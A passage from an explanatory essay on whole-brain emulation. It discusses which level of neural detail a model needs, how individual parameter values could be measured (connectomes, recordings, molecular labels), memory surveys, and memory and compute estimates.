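If the neuron and the model each fire 100 times in 22 seconds and 70 spikes match, $N_c$ is 3.6 and $\Gamma$ is 0.69. But a real neuron doesn't repeat itself exactly, so no model can be expected to score 1. If two recordings of the same neuron scored 0.80 against each other, the model would have predicted 0.69/0.80, or 86%, of the predictable spikes.

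*Can We Predict Every Spike?* (Naud and Gerstner, 2012) reports that the winner scored 76% by this measure for a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex. A plain integrate-and-fire model scored at most 38%. The winner was also an integrate-and-fire model, but its threshold jumped after every spike and fell back over 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds. This imitates adaptation, a neuron's tendency to fire less readily when it has just been active. The model had only three numbers left to fit, fewer than any other entry.

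No detailed model met the deadline, though one that arrived late would have come third. A detailed model can have close to a hundred parameters, and the difficulty may have been in finding good values for them, so the result doesn't show that ion channels are unimportant. Gerstner and Naud wrote that threshold models with adaptation "can predict all the predictable spikes". Their later figures support this for one fast-spiking type of inhibitory neuron, but not for the pyramidal cell, where the figure was 76%.

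The test also favoured simple models, because an electrode in the cell body bypasses the dendrites. In another round, experimenters added a second electrode 600 to 700 micrometres up the dendrite. A threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite won that round too, with 84%. But a cortical neuron receives signals at thousands of points. Gerstner and Naud also acknowledge that a model without ion channels can't predict the effects of a temperature change or a drug that blocks a channel.

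### Copying a detailed neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; journal version 2021) includes the dendrites that simpler neuron models omit. The researchers took a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from rat cortex, sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's output millisecond by millisecond.

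The copies were scored by AUC, the probability that a copy rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond when the detailed model fired than in one when it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect copy scores 1. A high score can be less impressive than it sounds because spikes are rare. A copy that wrongly predicted a spike in only 0.2% of milliseconds would still produce two false spikes per second, which is more than many cortical neurons fire.

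A network with only one hidden unit scored 0.997 at copying an integrate-and-fire neuron. To reach 0.991 for the detailed pyramidal cell, Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of seven layers with 128 channels each.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapse that pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised. They make the effect of one synapse depend on the activity of neighbouring synapses, and they stay active for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed the NMDA current from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.991.

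Some people took this to mean that every neuron is a deep network and that an emulation must include one for each. But Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, since a different design might do the same job with less. It soon did. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, gave their model a list of internal memory variables that fade at different speeds:

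$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + \lambda(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m_t, \qquad \kappa = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\tau$ is how long each memory variable lasts, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly new input can change it. A small neural network calculates the update $\Delta m_t$ from the latest synaptic input and the existing memories. Between 10 and 20 memory variables were enough. The leanest version first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only those totals to the network.

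| Copy of the detailed neuron | Fitted numbers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| Spieler and colleagues, smallest version that they report as accurate | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10 million | 0.991 |

The detailed neuron has 1,278 inputs, so even the integrate-and-fire copy needs well over a thousand numbers just to weight them. The smallest accurate copy uses about four numbers per input. (The integrate-and-fire result may be a little unfair, because Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted version never reached its own threshold.)

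The two studies agree that a neuron does more than add up its inputs, and that a copy needs several memories and some way for inputs to interact. They differ in how compactly their networks can represent this. A convolutional network has no lasting internal state, so it must work out the neuron's condition afresh from a long stretch of past input, whereas Spieler's model carries that condition forward. Neither study contradicts the competition's results, because there the current arrived at one or two points and the dendrites did little processing.

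This is good news for emulation, but both teams copied a computer model, so any mistake in that model is in the copies too. The variables in Spieler's copy also don't correspond to particular channels. A brain model made of such neurons could count as an emulation at the level of neurons if each cell gave the right output and the wiring was right, but a pharmacologist couldn't use it to find out what blocking NMDA receptors would do.

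### When one neuron changes a decision

Approximating anything seems risky if tiny disturbances can alter what an animal does. The best-known evidence is from Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*. They trained rats to respond when they felt weak electrical stimulation of the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. Then they made one neuron fire a short burst. The rats responded more often than in trials with no stimulation, and on average the burst produced a response in about 5% of trials. Inhibitory neurons had stronger but more variable effects than excitatory ones.

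*Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) reports that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve a rat's detection of touch. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that a few extra spikes in a single neuron quickly excite much of the surrounding network in awake mice. Mice can also learn to report the activation of small groups of neurons. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that they begin to notice at about 14 neurons and that their performance levels off at 37.

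These results count against level 3, because a model that replaced a few thousand neurons with their average activity would have no single neuron to stimulate. They are much weaker evidence that a model needs more detail than level 4, because the experimenters added spikes, which a level 4 model already contains. Showing that level 4 leaves out something important would require a molecular change that alters behaviour without first altering a variable in the model.

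Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021), in *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, tried to reproduce rats' responses to the stimulation of a single neuron, using a network of integrate-and-fire neurons. Stimulating a neuron for longer or more strongly makes little difference to how often a rat responds, but an irregular current produces responses much more often than a steady one. The network had 2,600 neurons of three types, about as many as a sphere of cortex 0.4 millimetres across contains, with adaptation and with synapses that weaken or strengthen during use. It didn't match the rats' behaviour at first, but it did so well once the team changed the part that reads the network's activity to respond to changes in activity instead of the total. They then built this detector from integrate-and-fire neurons as well. The model therefore needed an additional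 circuit, but no additional ion channels in any cell.

### What else might matter

Several other parts of the brain's biology could affect behaviour. For each one, the modeller must decide whether to simulate it in detail or replace it with a formula.

A model probably can't leave out neuromodulators entirely, since they affect mood, learning and attention. Sandberg and Bostrom counted over 200 of them and thought that a model would probably need all their interactions. However, it may not have to track the molecules. Simulations suggest that cells can detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away, and at roughly one synapse per cubic micrometre, a sphere of that radius contains some 30,000 synapses. A modeller could therefore divide the tissue into small blocks, calculate one dopamine concentration for each, and use it to adjust the thresholds and learning rates of the neurons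 inside. The formula for that adjustment would have to differ between types of cell, and someone would have to measure it.

**Gap junctions** are channels that join two neurons directly, so that current flows between them without a chemical signal. The formula is simple, with the current equal to a constant times the difference between the two voltages. Bernardi and colleagues simplified it further. In their network, a spike in one inhibitory neuron gives a small push to every other neuron of the same type. They left out the currents between spikes because earlier work suggested that these matter much less. This was good enough for their purpose, but it might fail in a circuit where gap junctions keep particular cells in step. The modeller would then need to know which cells the junctions join.

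Glia, the brain's other main cells, supply neurons with energy, insulate their fibres and clear up chemicals. They also send signals, in waves of calcium that can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling glia in as much detail as neurons would increase the storage required at least tenfold. That now looks too high, because more recent counts put glia at about the same number as neurons. Glial calcium changes over seconds or longer, so a glial cell probably responds more to the recent average of the activity around it than to individual spikes. If so, one or two slow variables per cell might be enough. Experimenters could check this by silencing the glia in a piece of tissue and seeing whether a model with those variables predicts the result.

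A typical protein in a synapse lasts for days or weeks, but a memory can last for decades, so something must keep restoring the synapse to its proper strength. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing synapses, but many may be backups for a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and then maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a handful of variables per synapse would account for most of what experimenters observe.

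One variable per synapse is almost certainly too few. Suppose two synapses are equally strong today, but one grew an hour ago and will shrink back by tomorrow, while the other has been stable for years. A model that stores only strength would predict the same future for both. Adding a second variable for stability would fix this without simulating proteins. The model must also allow for chance, because a chemical switch that is reliable in a large volume can flip at random in a space as small as a synapse. If 1% of switches flipped each year and nothing corrected them, about a third would be wrong after 40 years.

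The level of detail an emulation needs depends on how long it has to run. An emulation that only has to hold an hour of conversation could probably leave out the slow maintenance of synapses, but one that runs for a year has to include some version of it.

### Do brains have separate levels at all?

These replacements all assume a good formula exists. In 2025 the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued that there may not be one. They describe the brain's computation as "scale-inseparable", meaning that processes at different sizes depend on one another so closely that no level works on its own. They were writing about whether machines could be conscious, but if they are right, scale-inseparability is a serious problem for emulating behaviour too.

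The philosopher Rosa Cao has a related objection to multiple realizability, the idea that very different materials can support the same mental states. Cao argues that the more neuroscientists learn about what neurons do, the fewer things could take a neuron's place. For example, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so a substitute that responded only to spikes would not do everything a neuron does.

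We can state the disagreement precisely. Let $x$ be the detailed state of a brain and let $y = \pi(x)$ be a coarse summary of it, such as the voltages and synaptic strengths. A coarse model can work only if detailed states with the same summary go on to have nearly the same summaries later:

$$\pi(x_1) = \pi(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x_1') \approx \pi(x_2')$$

where the primes mark the states a moment later, given the same inputs. The two equally strong synapses break this rule when the summary contains only strength.

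A critic can argue that no level of the brain is separate from the others. Spikes let calcium into a cell, calcium turns genes on and off, the genes change which ion channels the cell makes, and the channels change its spikes. Engineers keep a computer's levels separate on purpose, but evolution had no reason to do so in brains. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could distinguish two tones. It worked, but it relied on physical quirks of that chip. Some parts were necessary even though they had no wired connection to the output, and the design worked poorly on other chips. A model of the circuit's logic alone would not have reproduced its behaviour. If evolution built brains in the same way, each detail a modeller added would require another, possibly down to individual molecules, which would make whole-brain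 emulation infeasible.

The best reply is that brains have to work despite molecular noise. Thompson's circuit evolved on a single chip in a steady environment, so it could rely on that chip's peculiarities. A brain repeatedly replaces most of its proteins, and its molecules are always moving. Evolution can't favour an ability that depends on the exact position of a molecule, for the same reason that a lasting memory can't depend on details that noise keeps scrambling.

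*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* describes a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron in which the random opening and closing of ion channels shifted spikes by an average of only 0.02 to 0.15 milliseconds. Randomness in whether synapses released neurotransmitter shifted them by 1 to 7 milliseconds. Any information in the exact behaviour of individual channels would be very hard to detect against this much larger synaptic noise. A model can replace both kinds of noise with random numbers that have the right statistics.

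Brains also tolerate some fairly large changes. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, ion channels work three times as fast for every 10°C of warming, so a fever that raises body temperature by 2°C would speed them up by about 25%. People with such a fever feel ill, but they keep their memories and remain recognisably themselves.

Noise is a good reason to leave out the positions of single molecules (level 10), but not the number of ion channels in a cell or the concentration of a protein, because these are averages over many molecules and can stay steady for years. A fever also affects every cell in much the same way, whereas a model's errors might not. The argument from noise therefore gives us some confidence that a model can work without tracking single molecules, but no reason to expect that one as coarse as level 4 would work.

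The examples of nitric oxide and the two synapses suggest another reply. When a summary leaves out something important, the modeller can often add it, as a gas concentration or a number for stability, without modelling everything else in finer detail. This also answers part of Cao's objection, since software can include any influence on a neuron that someone knows how to describe. Milinkovic and Aru could still be right if the model always needed more additions. Nobody knows how many a model of a human brain would need, and we are unlikely to find out through more argument.

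### Building the same circuit twice

We can find out for small circuits. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy: collect as much data as possible on the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual worms, fish and flies, and then see which details a faithful model needs. For a single circuit, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose the tests and the tolerance before building anything. Include drugs, stimulation of single neurons and a long run, as well as ordinary activity.
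2. Build a detailed model of the circuit and check it against the living tissue.
3. Build a coarser model of the same circuit, and fit it to the detailed one under some of the conditions.
4. Run both models under new conditions and measure the difference. Also run the detailed model twice with different random numbers, to see how much it differs from itself.
5. Use the coarser model wherever the difference is below the tolerance. Elsewhere, add a variable and try again, or keep the detail.

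A circuit of 500 neurons, for example, might have a tolerance of 10% in each neuron's firing rate. Two runs of the detailed model differ by 4%, and an integrate-and-fire version differs from it by 6%, so the simple version passes. When the experimenters raise the dopamine level, the difference grows to 30%. They add a formula in which dopamine lowers each neuron's threshold, fit it on half of the dopamine experiments, and get a difference of 8% on the other half. The circuit can now stay at level 4 with one extra variable, without a simulation of the dopamine receptors.

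Testing a whole circuit is important because errors that look harmless in one neuron can grow when neurons excite each other. Let $r$ be the circuit's average activity and $I$ the input from outside, and suppose each neuron's response equals $0.9r + I$. Then $r = 0.9r + I$, which gives $r = 10I$. If every model neuron responds just 1% too strongly, the equation becomes $r = 1.01(0.9r + I)$ and $r$ rises to $11.1I$, an error of 11%. For the same reason, a coarse model that passes with 500 neurons needs another test with 5,000.

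Researchers already have some of the tools for choosing the level of detail. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of Spieler's neurons. Researchers can change the number of memory variables in each neuron without changing the network's size, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the neurons or the wiring.

The level of detail can vary within one emulation. A circuit that relies on NMDA receptors may need elaborate dendrites, while its neighbour works well with simple neurons. However, a simplified model can match the detailed one because both leave out the same thing. If glia matter and neither model includes them, the two will still agree closely in step 4. Only the check against living tissue in step 2 can reveal the mistake, and the modeller must then add glia to the detailed model and start again.

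## Finding the values that make it one particular brain

The chosen level of detail determines a model's equations. Their parameters, such as the strengths of synapses and the densities of ion channels, still need values. Plausible values are enough for a generic brain, but emulating a particular person's brain requires many of that person's own values. In the standard plan, these have to come from a scan of dead tissue.

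### What electron microscopy leaves out

To map a connectome, researchers usually cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace the neurons from one picture to the next. The pictures show which cells meet at synapses, but they show very few of the molecules that determine what a synapse does.

A standard equation for the current that a synapse sends into the receiving cell is

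$$I = g\,s(t)\,(E - V)$$

where $V$ is the cell's voltage. The maximum conductance $g$ depends largely on how many receptor proteins sit in the cell's membrane. After a spike arrives, $s(t)$ rises from 0 towards 1 and fades again, at a speed that depends on the type of receptor. $E$ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the cell. If the cell is at −60 millivolts, receptors with $E = 0$ excite it and receptors with $E = -80$ inhibit it.

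Electron microscope images can help estimate $g$. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues recorded the signals between pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses under the electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, roughly in proportion to their size. It is harder to determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits. In mammals, the two types often look different, and software can guess fairly accurately which chemical a fruit-fly synapse releases from its appearance. But the effect also depends on the receptor. Glutamate excites most of the neurons it reaches in human cortex, yet it inhibits neurons in the lobster circuit described below.

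The pictures give almost no direct information about the speed of $s(t)$ or the ion channels in the rest of the cell, and they often don't show gap junctions. The neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote in 2013 that one could not simply "go from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons".

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions. Their map was a composite of five worms, including one larva and one male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes the wiring as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but possibly not sufficient.

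Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm since. OpenWorm, an open-science project that started in 2011, built software for the worm's neurons, muscles and body. But scientists had electrically recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to infer many values from other species. The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't learn or find its way to food.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, gets further, with 136 detailed neurons and a simulated body whose movements affect what the neurons sense. It wriggles towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by functional group. The model uses 14 types of ion channel, so giving every neuron its own density of each would take 1,904 numbers, not counting synapses. The developers then adjusted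 the synapses until the activity of the model's neurons rose and fell together roughly as it does in a real worm.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how well the wiring predicts the signals. They engineered worms whose neurons can be activated by light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they activated a single neuron with a laser spot about the size of the cell and recorded activity in the rest of the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of a stimulated neuron and a possible responder, about two-thirds of all such pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), the response was consistent enough to pass a strict statistical test.

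They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome. They set each connection's strength from the number of synapses between the two cells, its sign from gene activity, and its timing from standard assumptions. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more, but overall the predictions were worse than predicting the average response for every pair, scoring below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the score, but it stayed low as long as the model could use only the connections in the wiring diagram.

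Part of the reason is that some signals don't travel along the wiring. A neuron called RID has few and weak outgoing synapses, yet three types of neuron that weren't expected to respond to it did so strongly. Their responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and similar chemicals. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and some of these signals take less than a second.

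This doesn't show that chemicals drifting between cells matter as much in people. The chemicals can cross a worm's head quickly because it is tiny, and Randi and colleagues point out that a larger brain may limit their speed and reach. The worms in the study were also immobilised, and their genetic changes had made them sluggish even when free. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who expects to run a connectome as it stands, because even a perfect measurement of all the worm's synapses would give the wrong list of connections.

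Modellers have begun to test their models against these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Its developers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the resulting map with the real one. This is a better test than checking whether a simulated worm crawls realistically, though the model covers only a small part of the animal.

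### What it would take to measure the whole worm

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, blame the lack of a working model on missing measurements. They write of OpenWorm that "data was the limiting factor all along". They propose to measure an input-output function for every neuron, which is a rule for calculating the neuron's activity from that of all the cells that influence it by any route.

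Finding these values requires stimulating neurons in combination, because two inputs together may have an effect that neither has alone. The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 pairings. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one automated microscope could process 50,000 worms a year. To avoid aiming a laser at individual cells, they would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1-in-150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch. A flash of light would then activate one, two or three random neurons in most worms.

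Two particular neurons would both carry the switch in one worm out of 22,500, so a year's work would include only about two examples of each pair. Three particular neurons would all carry it in the same worm only once in 67 years. More microscopes would help, but a neuron's inputs can be on or off in about a million combinations if it has 20 of them. The modellers would have to assume that they can predict the neuron's response to most combinations from the few they had tried.

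The plan also pools data from thousands of worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Haspel and colleagues would therefore give each simulated worm values drawn from the measured range, then compare, say, a thousand simulated worms with a thousand real ones. They leave out learning because each recording would last only minutes. Even if the plan succeeded, it would produce a realistic population of worms, not a copy of any one of them.

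### Many settings, one rhythm

Drawing each value separately from its natural range could also fail to produce a working animal, because the values may have to suit one another. The classic evidence comes from a small circuit that controls muscles in a lobster's stomach. Three groups of neurons in the circuit fire in turn, repeating the sequence about every 1.5 seconds.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a model with one neuron for each group and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, in every possible combination:

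$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000 \text{ circuits}$$

They simulated all of them and compared the rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters. The last column below gives the number of bits needed to pick out one of the remaining circuits.

| Requirement | Circuits that meet it | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 24.3 |
| The neurons fire in the right order, with the right gaps and overlaps | 4,047,375 | 21.9 |
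| All 15 measures of timing are within the normal range for lobsters | 452,516 | 18.8 |
| All 15 are within 10% of one chosen circuit of medium speed | 633 | 9.3 |

Knowing that a circuit has a normal rhythm thus supplies fewer than 6 of the 24 bits. Even a very exact description of the rhythm leaves 633 candidate circuits. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits that have almost the same rhythm, although every listed conductance differs between them by a factor of three or more.

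Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, which means the data don't determine the parameters because many different settings fit equally well. More precise recordings of the same rhythm would help only up to a point. The study also found that circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced completely different rhythms, so even a scan that measured every synaptic strength perfectly would not be enough to predict a circuit's behaviour.

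Later work has found similar freedom in related models. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their permitted ranges in circuits with closely matched timing. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 different settings that produced similar rhythms. The rhythms survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. If brains are generally like this, emulation will be harder, because an electron microscope shows the synapses but not the channels.

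### Sloppy models

In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of processes inside cells and found the same pattern in all of them. The behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the others. They called such models "sloppy". Near the best fit, the error of a model grows approximately as

$$C \approx \tfrac12 \sum_k \lambda_k\, d_k^2$$

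where $d_k$ is how far the settings have moved along combination $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is how much the behaviour cares about that combination. In a typical sloppy model, the largest $\lambda$ is more than a million times the smallest. The uncertainty that the data leave in a combination is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so the data fix the most important combination at least a thousand times more tightly than the least important one.

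For example, suppose a neuron's output depends only on its excitation $a$ minus its inhibition $b$, and that $a - b = 2$. The true values might be 50 and 48, but 5 and 3 would produce the same output.

This could be encouraging for emulation, because the model needs only the correct difference between $a$ and $b$, which recording the output gives directly. Measuring the two values separately is less accurate. Independent errors of 5% in each would produce an error of about 3.5 in the difference, which is larger than the difference itself. Perhaps most of a brain's parameters don't need exact values, and a modeller who fits the right combinations can ignore the rest.

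If a drug then halves the inhibition, and the true values are 50 for excitation and 48 for inhibition, the output jumps from 2 to 26. A model with values of 5 and 3 predicts 3.5. That model fitted the original data perfectly but had the wrong mechanism, like a climate model tuned so that its errors cancel only in today's climate.

Marder's group found the same thing in real animals. The stomach circuits of different crabs behave alike at ordinary temperatures but break down in different ways when they get too hot. A model fitted to one crab's circuit at an ordinary temperature could easily break down in the heat the way another crab's does.

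Both readings are right for some purposes. A combination of parameters can be ignored if it makes no difference in any situation the emulation will meet. But an emulation of a person has to cope with sleep, illness, alcohol and years of learning, so far fewer combinations can be ignored than in a model of one steady rhythm. Collecting data under varied conditions narrows down the values. In the example, the drug raises the output by half of $b$, so measuring the increase shows that $b$ is 48 and therefore $a$ is 50. Prinz and colleagues likewise suggest that requiring their circuits to work under different neuromodulators would rule out more of them.

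### Ways to pin the values down

One way to fill in missing values is to train a model of the circuit on the task the circuit performs. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron that help a fruit fly see motion. They took the wiring from the connectome and treated the properties of the cells and synapses as unknown. All neurons of one type shared the same values, so a network of about 45,000 neurons had only 734 numbers to fit. The researchers then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, as one would train an artificial neural network.

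Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model without any recordings of neurons, but found that its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. They trained 50 copies from different random starting values. The copies didn't all reach the same solution, but those that did the task best also tended to match the real neurons best. The researchers argue that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains.

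This is probably the best evidence so far that a connectome can make up for a lot of missing data. But the conditions were favourable, because scientists know what the circuit does, evolution has tuned it to do that well, and the same small module repeats across the eye. A person's memories have no equivalent known task. A model could be good at remembering without having any particular memory, so no amount of training to remember well would give it one woman's memory of her wedding day.

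Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied a different source of information, recordings from a few neurons. They gave an artificial "student" network the same connections and connection strengths as a "teacher" network, but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's overall output often failed to reproduce its internal activity. Training it on the activity of a small subset of the teacher's neurons worked much better, and the student then predicted the activity of the remaining neurons. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, and much less on the size of the network.

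That would help greatly with large brains if it applied to them. But it assumes that the list of connections and their strengths are right, which the worm experiments give good reason to doubt. It also requires recordings of the individual while alive, which nobody has for a brain that arrives already preserved.

Stimulating neurons gives information that passive recording can't. If a hidden cell drives both X and Y, their activity will rise and fall together even if X has no effect on Y. Switching X on at random times reveals the difference. Let $L$ record when the light is on. In the simplest case, the strength of X's influence on Y is

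$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(L, Y)}{\operatorname{cov}(L, X)}$$

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. The hidden cell drops out of the formula because it has no connection with the timing of the light. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes combining such experiments with the wiring diagram to estimate a fly's "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. The analysis suggests that fly brains work largely through small, nearly independent groups of neurons. If so, experimenters could study one group at a time.

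Molecular labels are the most promising option for a dead human brain. Expansion microscopy swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it preserves many of the proteins, so researchers can label receptors and channels. Molecular maps already exist for the worm *C. elegans*. *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites* (Wang, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the neurotransmitters that its neurons use. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps which neurons could signal to one another through neuropeptides.

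Turning labels into numbers requires knowing how molecules relate to behaviour. The detail-first studies of small animals that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend could reveal this relationship, and modellers could then apply it to larger brains. Nobody has shown that this works, and another example from the worm suggests it may be difficult. One of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons has the molecules needed to inhibit a partner through glutamate, but overall it excites that partner because it also releases a neuropeptide.

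A practical plan for a human would probably combine these methods. Experiments on other brains would supply the properties of each type of cell and synapse, while the person's own scan would supply the wiring, the size of each synapse and the molecular labels. Most of what makes the emulation a copy of that particular person would then depend on the scan. A mistake in the formula that converts synapse size to strength would cause errors in the same direction across trillions of synapses, so they wouldn't average out.

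### Learning the whole rule from recordings

Developers of learned models avoid most of these measurements by fitting a large neural network to recorded activity.

In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained several networks to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The best predictions held up for about 20 seconds. In one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. Extrapolating from that trend, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

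The most impressive learned model of a mammal's brain comes from MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In April 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues described a network trained on the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in mice watching natural videos. The network predicts each neuron's response from the video and the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed. After a little extra training it also works for a new mouse.

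The model also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving dots and patterns of noise. This counts in favour of learned models, because a model that had merely memorised typical responses to natural videos would have failed. Wang and colleagues could also predict a neuron's anatomical type from what the network had learned about its responses.

Still, the network is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Its simulated neurons are outputs of a shared calculation and don't act on one another, so silencing one doesn't affect the rest, as it would in a real brain. As in the diary problem, there is also no reason to expect the network to contain memories the mouse wasn't using during the recording, even though the data are far better.

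Stanford's planned digital twin of the human brain would extend the approach to people. The Transmitter reported doubts about its feasibility, and the limits of human brain recordings support them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that single human neurons are recorded only in clinical settings and in very small volumes of tissue. A probe that recorded 1,000 neurons would capture about one in every 86 million in the patient's brain. Methods that cover the whole brain, such as functional MRI, blur together many thousands of cells.

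Such a twin might well be useful for predicting how a typical brain responds to a film or a drug, even if none of its values were right for a particular person. For an emulation, learned models seem more valuable as a source of measurements. A network that predicts how each neuron responds to thousands of images gives the builder of a mechanistic model many more conditions to fit.

### Can anyone read a memory from a preserved brain?

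Whether a scan could supply an individual's values depends on where the brain stores them. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference.

In the survey, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, as opposed to molecular details. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, put the same statement to people who work on preserving bodies for possible revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 81% agreed, but they are not a neutral group. Respondents to the first survey agreed much less about what a scan would have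 to show. Most thought that reading a memory would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, which is much more than an ordinary connectome contains.

The survey then described a brain preserved under ideal conditions, first with chemicals that lock its structure in place, then by cooling. The median estimate of the chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some memories was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

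Two further survey questions bear closely on the problem of missing values. Both asked how likely it is that someone could in theory build an emulation with an animal's long-term memories, given a complete structural map of its brain and detailed recordings. The median answer was 40% if the recordings came from other members of its species and 62% if they came from the same animal. Neuroscientists therefore think that recording the individual would help a lot, though many doubt that even this would be enough.

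People who replied to a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave median guesses of around 2045 for a worm emulation, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the others contacted replied. The memory researchers were less optimistic about decoding memories, with a median of 30% against 50% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

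We could learn more from an experiment than from another survey. Researchers could teach each of 20 mice one of two routes through a maze, preserve their brains and give the scans to a team that doesn't know which mouse learned which route. The team would get all 20 right by guessing only about once in a million attempts. Success would show that at least one kind of memory leaves a readable trace in preserved tissue. The team would still have to find the values that let a model use that memory to run the maze.

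## Estimating memory, processing and cost

Once a modeller has chosen a level of detail, simple multiplication gives the size of the computer:

$$\text{memory} = N \times b, \qquad \text{processing} = N \times k \times f$$

$N$ is the number of entities in the model, such as synapses, and $b$ is the number of bytes that describe each one (a byte is 8 bits). The computer updates each entity $f$ times per simulated second, and each update takes $k$ operations. The processing figure is for a model that runs as fast as a real brain. A model running at a tenth of that speed needs a tenth of the FLOP/s but the same amount of memory.

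Sandberg and Bostrom did these sums for most of their eleven levels. Four of them are:

| Level of detail | Memory | Processing (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 8 bytes = 8,000 terabytes | 10<sup>15</sup> × 10 × 10<sup>3</sup>, given as 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments × 10 bytes = 10,000 terabytes | 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>22</sup> |
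| Proteins | 10<sup>19</sup> concentrations × 1 byte = 10<sup>7</sup> terabytes | 10<sup>19</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>26</sup> |
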